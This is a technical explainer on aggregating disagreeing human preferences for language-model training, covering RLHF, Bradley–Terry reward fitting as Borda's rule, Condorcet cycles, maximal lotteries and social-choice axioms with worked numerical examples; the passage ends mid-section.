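# Learning a distribution over responses from pairwise human preferences

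## What does it mean to learn a distribution over responses?

Companies that build language models ask people to compare the models' answers, and train the models on the comparisons. People often disagree about which of two answers is better. The usual training method combines everyone's judgements into one score per answer and trains the model to give high-scoring answers. Another approach, which borrows from voting theory, turns the judgements into a probability for each answer, so the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another.

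This kind of disagreement extends well beyond politics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel tips. Each person saw 20 of the requests and picked a favourite from four responses to each. For a question about redecorating a living room, one response stressed personal style and another stressed practicality and durability. Preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 language models in the study varied far less, and their English answers matched the preferences of only 41% of the participants.

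### A language model is already a set of probabilities

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one of them. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. So for any prompt, the model already defines a distribution, meaning a probability for every response it could produce. Researchers call this distribution a policy.

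The probabilities can be very uneven. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) reports them for four candidate responses to one prompt, using Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not yet been trained on human preferences. After the probabilities were rescaled to add up to one across the four responses, one response had 95.6%, another had 4.4%, and the other two combined had less than a thousandth of a percent.

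Learning a distribution over responses means working out from people's comparisons what the probabilities ought to be, then adjusting the model's existing probabilities to match. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) splits the job in the same way. It first chooses a rule with desirable properties for turning preferences into a distribution, then trains the model until its own distribution comes close to the rule's output.

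### The standard pipeline

Most of this work sets out to replace or repair reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating good examples. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes, developers then collect human comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to them, and train the original model, called the policy, to score well on the reward model.

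A labeller is a person who compares two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. In one of Anthropic's early interfaces, the labeller chatted with the model and chose between two possible replies. Many interfaces also have the labeller rate how much better the preferred reply is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced this rating to which reply won before training. This loses information, because a pairwise comparison is simple to collect but can hide how strongly someone feels, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Other projects collect rankings. For *CoVal* (2026), a dataset from OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects. One ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons.

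**Reward model.** A reward model is a function r that gives each response a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that a labeller prefers response a to response b depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. In practice the reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the number, and developers fit it by making the following loss as small as possible on average over the comparisons:

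loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Minimising the average loss finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. When labellers disagree about a pair, no score gap can agree with every choice. If there are only two responses and 65 of 100 labellers prefer the first, the best-fitting gap is about 0.62, where σ equals 0.65.

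**Policy optimisation.** Developers then adjust the policy π to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(π, reference model).

The reference model is usually the model before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives. τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too strongly against it tends to produce bad responses that score well.

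If the policy can take any shape, this objective has an exact solution, which the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives. Each response's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r / τ), so a small τ magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely and 60% of labellers prefer the first. The fitted rewards then differ by about 0.41, and with τ at 0.1 the trained policy gives the first response 98% of the time. With no penalty, it always gives the first response, and *BEYOND RLHF AND NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that it would do so however small the lead. RLHF does produce a distribution, but its spread depends heavily on the reference model and on τ, which developers choose for other reasons.

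Developers of production systems usually repeat these steps, collecting new comparisons and refitting. RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence that also includes tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

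### One hundred labellers and three responses

A small example makes the vocabulary of voting theory concrete. Suppose 100 labellers have views on three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt:

| Number of labellers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C |
| 35 | B, C, A |
| 25 | C, A, B |

A profile gives the share of the population that holds each possible ranking. In this example, 40% of labellers rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The preference probability P(a over b) is the share of labellers who prefer a to b, found by adding up the groups that rank a higher. P(A over B) is therefore 40% + 25% = 65%, P(B over C) is 40% + 35% = 75%, and P(C over A) is 35% + 25% = 60%. The margin is P(a over b) minus P(b over a), which for A over B is 65% − 35%, or 30 percentage points.

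| Comparison | Labellers who agree | Preference probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40 + 25 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| B over C | 40 + 35 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C over A | 35 + 25 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Each probability in the other direction is one minus the original, so P(B over A) is 0.35, P(C over B) is 0.25 and P(A over C) is 0.40.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. There is none here, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Each of the hundred labellers has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. A reward model can't reproduce the cycle, since A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

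Kim and colleagues distinguish two maps that together lead from these people to a trained model. The first maps the profile to the preference probabilities, as in the addition above. The second maps the preference probabilities to a policy. A training method carries out the second map, because its data normally contain comparisons rather than full rankings. A probabilistic aggregation rule, also called a probabilistic social choice function, maps a profile directly to a probability distribution over responses. A training method implements such a rule if, for every possible profile, applying the two maps in turn produces the same distribution as the rule.

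That condition is restrictive because reducing a profile to pairwise comparisons can lose information. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A, every preference probability is one half. The same is true if half ranks B, A, C and the other half ranks C, A, B. A is the favourite of half the first population and of nobody in the second, but no method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish the two. The hundred labellers are an exception. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Since the probabilities of these statements add up to exactly 2, every labeller must hold one of the three rankings listed, and the comparisons determine the profile.

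People's preferences don't determine what the model should do. It could give the response with the best average result against the others. It could sample from a maximal lottery, a distribution that no other distribution beats in expected margin. Or it could use random dictatorship, which gives each response a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. For the same hundred people, these rules give three different answers, and they differ even in which response they make most likely. Hitzig and colleagues, who had to reduce their participants' views to a score, say that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences and that any one score builds in a particular compromise.

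Real training is more complicated than the example. The reference model is an extra input, so Holliday and colleagues define their rules to take both a profile and a starting distribution. Teaching a model to prefer A to B may also change its probability for C if C resembles one of them, but they deliberately leave this effect out to study the aggregation on its own. Comparisons are also sparse. The 1,399 profiles that they take from CoVal have about 17 labellers each, and with 17 people a true split of 60 to 40 has a sampling error of about 12 percentage points. Many preference datasets would not support even that estimate, because it requires several people to judge the same responses. Zhang and colleagues designed their dataset partly to address this, and its nearly 200,000 comparisons include more than 2,500 sets of responses that at least ten people judged.

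The choice of candidate responses also limits the result, because an aggregation rule can only divide probability among the responses shown to the labellers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from current chat models in the ordinary way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no response that leaned towards traditional values, and a similar share contained none that put security ahead of self-expression.

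### What the probabilities are probabilities of

The 0.65 in the table is the share of people who prefer A to B. In a Bradley–Terry model, every response has an underlying strength and each choice is a noisy reflection of it, so the same data could come from 100 identical labellers who all lean slightly towards A and each choose it 65% of the time. Always answering A would suit the underlying preference of all those labellers, but in the example it goes against 35 people who are quite sure they prefer B. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard approach as treating labellers as interchangeable and their conflicts as errors about a shared truth. That approach works tolerably well where people mostly agree. Actual data presumably mix real disagreement with ordinary inconsistency, and asking the same person the same question more than once would help to tell them apart.

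Researchers also talk about distributions over reward values, which are different from distributions over responses. Suppose 40 people would rate a response 9 out of 10 and 60 people would rate it 2. A reward model can represent this spread of ratings rather than only the average of 4.8. The spread describes how people value one response, but it doesn't determine how often a language model should give that response. A developer could estimate the spread for every candidate response, choose the one with the best average or the best worst case, and still end up with a model that always answers the same way.

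A distribution over responses is a property of the policy. If the policy gives response A a probability of 0.5, a user who sends the prompt many times will receive A about half the time. This randomness arises when the model answers, and it would remain even if every labeller were perfectly consistent and the developers knew every reward exactly.

### Origins

Most of the theory is much older than language models. Borda and Condorcet wrote about voting in France in the 1780s. Zermelo proposed what is now the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry developed it independently in 1952. Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn worked out their theory in 1984. RLHF developed separately. Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons in 2017 to train agents that played Atari games, others applied the idea to language models from 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous at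 the end of 2022. The two lines of research met in about 2023. That year, Mishra applied classical results on voting to RLHF, and Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy towards the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. Around the same time, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard reward modelling already followed Borda's voting rule.

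## What does a single reward model do when labellers disagree?

When labellers disagree, a Bradley–Terry model that fits one score per response settles the conflict by Borda's rule. A response's Borda score is the share of labellers who prefer it to another candidate, averaged over all the other candidates. The model ranks responses exactly by Borda score if each response can take any score and labellers compare every pair equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Halpern and colleagues trace the proof's central equation back to Zermelo.

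### The Borda theorem

Take one pair of responses and write d for the gap r(a) − r(b). With unlimited data, the pair contributes this much to the loss:

−P(a over b) × log σ(d) − P(b over a) × log σ(−d).

Differentiating with respect to d gives σ(d) − P(a over b), the model's probability minus the actual share of labellers. If a and b were the only responses, the best gap would make the two equal. But r(a) also appears in every other comparison that involves a. At the minimum, the differences therefore have to cancel for each response:

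sum over every b other than a of [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a over b)] = 0.

Dividing this first-order condition by the number of other candidates shows that a's average fitted probability of winning equals its Borda score. The individual probabilities can all be wrong as long as each response's average is right.

It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Define f(t) as the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all m candidates. When t = r(a), the sum includes a's comparison with itself, which adds σ(0), or one half. The first-order condition then gives

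f(r(a)) = (m − 1) × Borda(a) + ½.

The same function f applies to every response, and it always rises with t because each of its terms does. So r(a) is greater than r(b) exactly when a has a higher Borda score than b.

When preferences are unanimous, the best-fitting gap between rewards can be infinite, so theorists usually add a small penalty on the squared rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of r(a) to the condition. Because this term also increases with r(a), the order of the rewards stays the same.

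For the hundred labellers with views on A, B and C, the Borda scores are:

- A: (0.65 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.525
- B: (0.35 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.55
- C: (0.60 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.425

B wins, although 65 of the 100 labellers prefer A to B. Solving the first-order condition gives rewards of about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, which imply these probabilities:

| Comparison | Share of labellers | Fitted probability |
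|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Each fitted probability is about 17 points too low. The errors cancel because every response wins one of these comparisons and loses another.

The result also depends on how often labellers see each pair, so collecting comparisons unevenly can change which response gets the highest reward even if no labeller's preferences change. If the same 100 people compared A with B ten times as often as either other pair, the model would give A a reward about 0.5 higher than B's.

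### Five people and three colours

The running example has a Condorcet cycle, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers some other option to it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with no cycle, in which five people rank three colours from best to worst. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

Blue is the favourite of a majority and beats each of the others by three votes to two. Under Borda's original scoring, a colour gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, so red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2. Dividing by ten, the most points a colour could get, gives Borda scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2.

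If green is removed, blue wins with a Borda score of 0.6 to red's 0.4, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Green affected the result because the two people who prefer red put green between red and blue, so their preference for red counts for two places. The three who prefer blue put red directly behind blue, so their preference counts for one.

The effect on a trained model can be large. The fitted reward for red is about 0.31 higher than the reward for blue when green is among the candidates, and about 0.41 lower when it isn't. If the reference model finds the colours equally likely and τ is 0.1, removing green changes the policy from answering red about 95% of the time to answering blue about 98% of the time.

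Some developers avoid this outcome, perhaps without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which discards the size of the majority. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue comes first. For the hundred labellers, however, each response wins one contest and all three tie.

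### The case for Borda

Red is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. A response that few people dislike is appealing for a model that gives the same answer to millions. Critics usually object that the rule favours bland responses, because a distinctive response that many people love and many others hate will score lower.

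Borda can also identify the response with the highest average utility, which is how much people value it on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking by Borda and ranking by average utility give the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, with mild conditions on the distribution's shape. Ordinary inconsistency in people's judgements might roughly meet these conditions. Halpern and colleagues point out that reward modelling has worked well on tasks where labellers largely agree.

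The agreement with average utility fails when a minority cares much more than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less often, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

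Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer a response because it only uses each person's ranking. It replaces the value a person places on a response with the share of candidates they rank below it, so a desperate need and a mild preference can count the same. This also stops a small group with extreme views from dominating. The problem lies partly in the data, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

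They also measured the effect of combining two conflicting standards in one reward model. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, half of the comparisons record which response is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer from a model.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
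|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreaks. One alternative model learned a distribution of possible rewards for each response. Judging responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%, with an accuracy of 66.2%. The data contained enough information to flag many of the dangerous responses, but averaging it into a single score lost that information.

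Borda's rule also gives labellers a reason to lie. Suppose 10 of the 40 people who rank A, B, C claim to prefer C to B. B's Borda score falls from 0.55 to 0.50 and C's rises to 0.475, while A's stays at 0.525. A, the first choice of those 10 people, now wins.

### Majorities that no reward can reproduce

Some of these problems come from the Bradley–Terry fit, and another way of choosing the scores might avoid them. But when the majority preferences contain a Condorcet cycle, no choice of scores can match them all. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as capturing a set of preferences if r(a) is greater than r(b) whenever more than half of labellers prefer a to b. It proves that, when no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

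If the majority preferences contain a cycle, no scores can agree with all of them, because some response would need a higher score than itself. If there is no cycle, we can start from any response and keep moving to one that beats the current one. This process must stop because there are finitely many responses, and the response where it stops beats all the others. We give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest. The resulting scores agree with every majority.

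The theorem concerns only which option the majority prefers in each pair. The five people's majority preferences contain no cycle, so scores of 3 for blue, 2 for red and 1 for green reproduce them. The Bradley–Terry fit still puts red first, because it has to match average probabilities.

Reproducing the exact probabilities is harder still. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. If 60% of labellers prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, so the odds of a over c must be 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Among people with consistent rankings, the share who prefer a to c could be anything from 20% to 100%.

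How often cycles occur depends on what one assumes about people. Liu and colleagues drew random shares for the six possible rankings of three responses and found a cycle about 6% of the time. They also prove that if at least three labellers rank the responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The result still holds if labellers tend to rank better responses higher, as long as the differences in quality stay within fixed limits.

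This is less serious for reward models than it sounds, because the theorem counts a cycle anywhere in the set, including one among mediocre responses that a well-trained model would rarely give. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with 51 to 53% of the vote. No reward can match all of those majorities, but the fourth response also has the highest Borda score, 0.52, so the standard fit would rank it first. Cycles are most harmful among the best responses, as with A, B and C.

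### From rewards to a policy

Small differences in reward matter because the factor exp(r / τ) magnifies them when the KL penalty is weak. Starting from a reference model that finds A, B and C equally likely, the fitted rewards lead to these policies:

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

As τ approaches zero, the policy's probability of choosing B approaches one. The labellers' opinions are the same in every row, so the policy's spread is a poor measure of how much they disagree.

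Liu and colleagues, following Xiao and colleagues, call this preference collapse and note that developers typically keep τ small. The collapse can occur even when the reward model is perfect. If 60% of labellers prefer one of two responses and the reference model gives both equal probability, only τ = 1 reproduces the 60 to 40 split, and any smaller value exaggerates the majority.

Borda scores determine which responses gain probability relative to the reference model, but which response ends up most likely also depends on the probabilities the reference model gave them. In the example from Qwen2.5-7B, one response started at 95.6% and another at 4.4%. If those two were the only candidates and τ were 0.1, the less likely one would overtake the other once more than about 58% of labellers preferred it. If τ were 1, more than 95.6% would have to prefer it.

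Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a perfectly balanced cycle, in which three people each hold one of its three rankings. All the Borda scores are equal, so the rewards should be too. In practice, random variation in training will leave one response slightly ahead. A reward lead of 0.05 is enough to give that response 99% of the probability when τ is 0.01. A stronger KL penalty would prevent this, but they object that it would do so by holding the policy close to the reference model, whose probabilities were not chosen to reflect human preferences. Other penalties can keep the policy spread out without tying it to the reference model in this way.

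### Near-duplicate responses

Removing green changed the winner between red and blue. Adding a copy of an existing response can also change the winner. Suppose the hundred labellers' candidates include a second wording of B. It compares with A and C exactly as B does, and half of the labellers prefer it to the original. A's Borda score becomes (0.65 + 0.65 + 0.40) / 3, or 0.567. Each wording of B gets 0.533 and C gets 0.367. A now wins because most labellers prefer A to B, and the second wording adds another comparison in which they prefer A.

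Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings affects the rewards, although it reflects the sampling process more than anyone's preferences.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that when a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two should get nearly equal rewards and all other rewards should barely change. They prove that the standard fit does not meet this requirement, even with unlimited data.

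Their fix is to give each response a weight. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and a response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to that response than to any other candidate. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses.

Three candidates at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1,1) at (0.9,1) reduces the weight of (1,1) to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is close to the 0.375 that (1,1) had alone, and the weights of the other two corners fall only slightly. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit passes their test if each labeller's opinions change gradually from one response to similar ones. In the example with two wordings of B, giving each wording half the weight of A or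 C puts B back in first place.

They tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also simulated three types of labeller, who valued food, art and romance differently. On the original dataset, the standard fit gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance. After they added near-duplicates, descriptions about art had the highest average. The weighted fit gave roughly the same averages on both datasets.

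They designed the test to show the problem, and say that it doesn't reveal how common the problem is in real data. The weights also depend on how similarity is measured. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close together in the space but deserve very different rewards.

### Rewards that share parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have its own score, and under that assumption the fit always respects unanimous preferences. If every labeller prefers a to b, then any labeller who prefers b to a third response also prefers a to that response. This means a does at least as well as b against every other response. It also beats b directly, so its Borda score is higher.

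Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because they compute every score with the same parameters. Sharing parameters also lets them score responses that no labeller has seen. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of numbers, called features, that describe the response. This is like training only a final layer on top of a frozen language model. The paper proves that, for Bradley–Terry and a wide range of similar losses, the best fit can give one response a lower reward than another even when every labeller prefers the first.

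Their example has three responses with two features each: a at (2,1), b at (1,1) and c at (0,0). Two thirds of labellers rank them a, b, c, and the rest rank them in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of zero. The example then adds a near-copy of each response. The copy of c has a very slightly lower first feature and a second feature that is higher by even less, and every labeller prefers it to c. Comparisons between distant responses still dominate the loss, so the weights hardly change, and the copy gets a lower reward than c because its first feature is lower.

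Switching to majority votes doesn't solve this. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only the direction of each majority will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. Their own method ranks responses from the top down. For each place, it considers only the responses that a linear reward could put there without reversing any unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. The method requires each labeller's ranking to follow some linear reward, which developers can't easily check.

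A larger reward model doesn't necessarily fix this failure. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that it persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their counterexamples get bigger as the reward model does, and the one for polynomials of degree 10 uses 112 responses. They suspect that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but haven't proved it.

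They trace the failure to a limit on reward gaps. When labellers disagree, the loss penalises large gaps, so the fit uses its limited gaps on the comparisons that reduce the loss most. Those tend to be comparisons between very different responses, or kinds of comparison that appear often in the data. The fitted rewards can therefore fail to reflect a unanimous preference between two similar responses.

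Changing the data may help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the feature differences all have the same length. Developers can easily rescale the differences, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons. Even if the data meet both conditions, the fitted reward can contradict a majority preference.

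Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead build the requirements into the fit. They allow each response an adjustment on top of its linear reward, and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, dropping some where the majorities form a cycle. New responses have no adjustment, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. They also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

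They tested the method on rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for discussion. Each trial combined 500 topics. An ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences, while the second version of the new method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. So a single reward model can reverse unanimous preferences in real rankings, but it reverses those of a divided majority far more often. Both methods were fitted to these same comparisons, so the gap could be smaller on new responses.

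## What properties should a rule that returns a distribution have?

In voting theory, an axiom is a requirement that a rule must meet for every possible profile. Examples include respecting unanimous preferences and ignoring a second wording of the same response. No rule meets every proposed axiom, so choosing how to train a model partly means choosing which axioms to give up.

Three rules illustrate the choices. Borda gives all the probability to the response with the highest Borda score. Maximal lotteries selects a distribution that no other distribution beats in expected margin. Random dictatorship draws one labeller at random and returns that labeller's favourite response.

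The table applies them to two familiar profiles. Of the hundred labellers, 40 rank A > B > C, 35 rank B > C > A, and 25 rank C > A > B. Of the five people choosing colours, two rank red > green > blue and three rank blue > red > green.

| Rule | Hundred labellers | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B 100% | red 100% |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | blue 100% |
| Random dictatorship | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | blue 60%, red 40% |

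### Equal treatment and efficiency

A rule is anonymous if it returns the same distribution when two labellers swap rankings, so no labeller counts for more than another. It is neutral if swapping the names of two responses swaps their probabilities, so only the labellers' preferences can favour a response. RLHF with a KL penalty is not neutral, because it favours responses that the reference model already makes likely.

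Together, these axioms can require a rule to randomize. If 50 people prefer A and 50 prefer B, a rule that always picks one response can't treat the two sides equally, as Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. In a balanced Condorcet cycle of three responses, the rule must give each one a probability of one third.

**Pareto efficiency.** A response should get no probability if there is another response that everyone prefers to it. All five people prefer red to green, so green should get no probability. This is close to a minimum standard for training, and all three rules meet it.

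A stronger version of efficiency compares whole distributions, which requires an assumption about how labellers compare them. One common assumption is that, if one response is drawn from each of two distributions, a labeller prefers the distribution more likely to give the response they like better. These are called pairwise-comparison preferences. A distribution is then efficient if there is no other distribution that some labellers prefer to it and none like less.

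Maximal lotteries pass this stronger test, but random dictatorship fails it. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives an example in which three people rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b. Random dictatorship returns a 60% of the time, b 20% and c 20%. The first three people would prefer always getting a. The other two would be indifferent on this assumption, because each would lose a 20% chance of their favourite and avoid a 20% chance of their least favourite.

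### Following majorities

Condorcet consistency requires a rule to give a Condorcet winner all the probability. Blue is the Condorcet winner for the five people, so the model should always answer blue. This is appealing because no majority would prefer another response. Borda fails this requirement because it chooses red, and random dictatorship fails it because it answers red 40% of the time.

Smith consistency extends Condorcet consistency to profiles without a Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. A Smith-consistent rule gives probability only to responses in this set. If most of the hundred labellers preferred each of A, B and C to a fourth response, D, then D should get zero probability. Suppose a rule picks the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise chooses uniformly among all the responses.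 This rule is Condorcet consistent but would give D a probability of one quarter.

Maximal lotteries are Smith consistent. If a distribution gave some probability to D, moving that probability to A, B and C in their existing proportions would produce a distribution that beats the original in expected margin, so the original could not have been maximal.

How often the two requirements differ depends on the number of candidates. Brandl and colleagues report simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three candidates and 59% of the time with 50.

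### Adding and removing responses

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires, roughly, that a choice between A and B not depend on C. The exact wording matters for distributions, and *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) applies the axiom to the group's preferences between distributions. Whether the group prefers "always A" to "half A, half B" may then depend only on what people think of A and B. Comparing distributions by expected margin meets this condition because the calculation uses only the margins between responses in those distributions.

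The condition allows the probabilities of A and B to change when C is added. Without C, the maximal lottery for the hundred labellers always returns A, which beats B 65 to 35. With C, it returns B 20% of the time. Maximal lotteries therefore lack regularity, the property that adding an option never increases the probability of an existing one. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) proves this with three voters, two of whom prefer one option to another. Adding a third option that completes a balanced cycle raises the losing option's probability from zero to one third. Random dictatorship is regular, because a new option can only take first places away from existing ones.

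Maximal lotteries do satisfy a weaker requirement called contraction, which means that removing a response with zero probability leaves the distribution maximal. Removing green therefore leaves blue at 100%, whereas it changes Borda's winner from red to blue.

Borda can avoid that change by scoring responses against a fixed larger collection. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Brandl and Brandt distinguish this broad version from a narrow version, which scores responses only against the others on offer. The broad version satisfies contraction, which the narrow version violates, but its result depends on people's opinions of responses that aren't on offer. A fitted reward model works much like the broad version. Its scores stay fixed, but they depend on which responses the labellers compared during training.

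**Independence of clones.** Clones are responses that sit next to each other in every labeller's ranking. Adding a clone of B should leave the probabilities of A and C unchanged. This matters for generated text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Among the hundred labellers, adding a second wording of B changed Borda's winner. Maximal lotteries keep A at 50% and C at 30%, and random dictatorship keeps them at 40% and 25%.

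Composition consistency is a stricter axiom that also requires the rule to divide the clones' probability as if the clones were the only candidates. Suppose the 35 people who rank B first prefer its original wording and the other 65 prefer the new one. Random dictatorship gives the original wording 35% and the new wording nothing, because nobody ranks the new wording first overall. If the two wordings were the only candidates, the new one would get 65%, so random dictatorship fails composition consistency. Maximal lotteries satisfy it, and in this example they give all of B's 20% to the new wording, which the majority prefers.

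### Adding and changing labels

Monotonicity requires that moving a response up in someone's ranking, without reordering the others, never reduces its probability. If a rule isn't monotonic, collecting more favourable labels for a response could make the trained model give that response less often. Borda and random dictatorship are monotonic. Kim and colleagues list maximal lotteries as non-monotonic.

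For example, suppose 10 of the 25 people who rank C, A, B had ranked C, B, A instead. The margin for A over B would be 10 percentage points rather than 30, and the maximal lottery would give A 62.5%, B 25% and C 12.5%. If those 10 people then move A above B, this restores the original profile, and A's probability falls to 50%. It falls because raising A weakens B, the response that beats C, and C beats A.

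**Population consistency** requires that if two groups of labellers, say French and Brazilian, each lead to the same distribution, pooling them leads to that distribution too. All three rules satisfy it. For maximal lotteries, the margins in the merged group are weighted averages of the margins in the two groups, so a distribution that nothing beats in either group remains unbeaten.

The axiom guarantees nothing when the groups start with different distributions. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that small changes in the mix of two populations can move the maximal lottery substantially, even if no majority preference reverses. The paper proposes a variant that optimises the worst case over a range of plausible mixes.

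**Participation.** A labeller should never get a worse result by labelling honestly than by staying away. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) proves that maximal lotteries satisfy this property under pairwise-comparison preferences. A stricter standard, based on stochastic dominance, requires that taking part give the labeller at least as high an expected utility for every set of utilities that fits their ranking. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) reports that no Condorcet-consistent rule meets this stricter standard when there are at least four responses and 12 labellers.

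Under random dictatorship, each new labeller increases the chance that their favourite response is chosen, unless it was already certain to be. But under a Condorcet-consistent rule, one extra labeller usually can't change the result when the winner has a comfortable lead.

### Honest labels and fair shares

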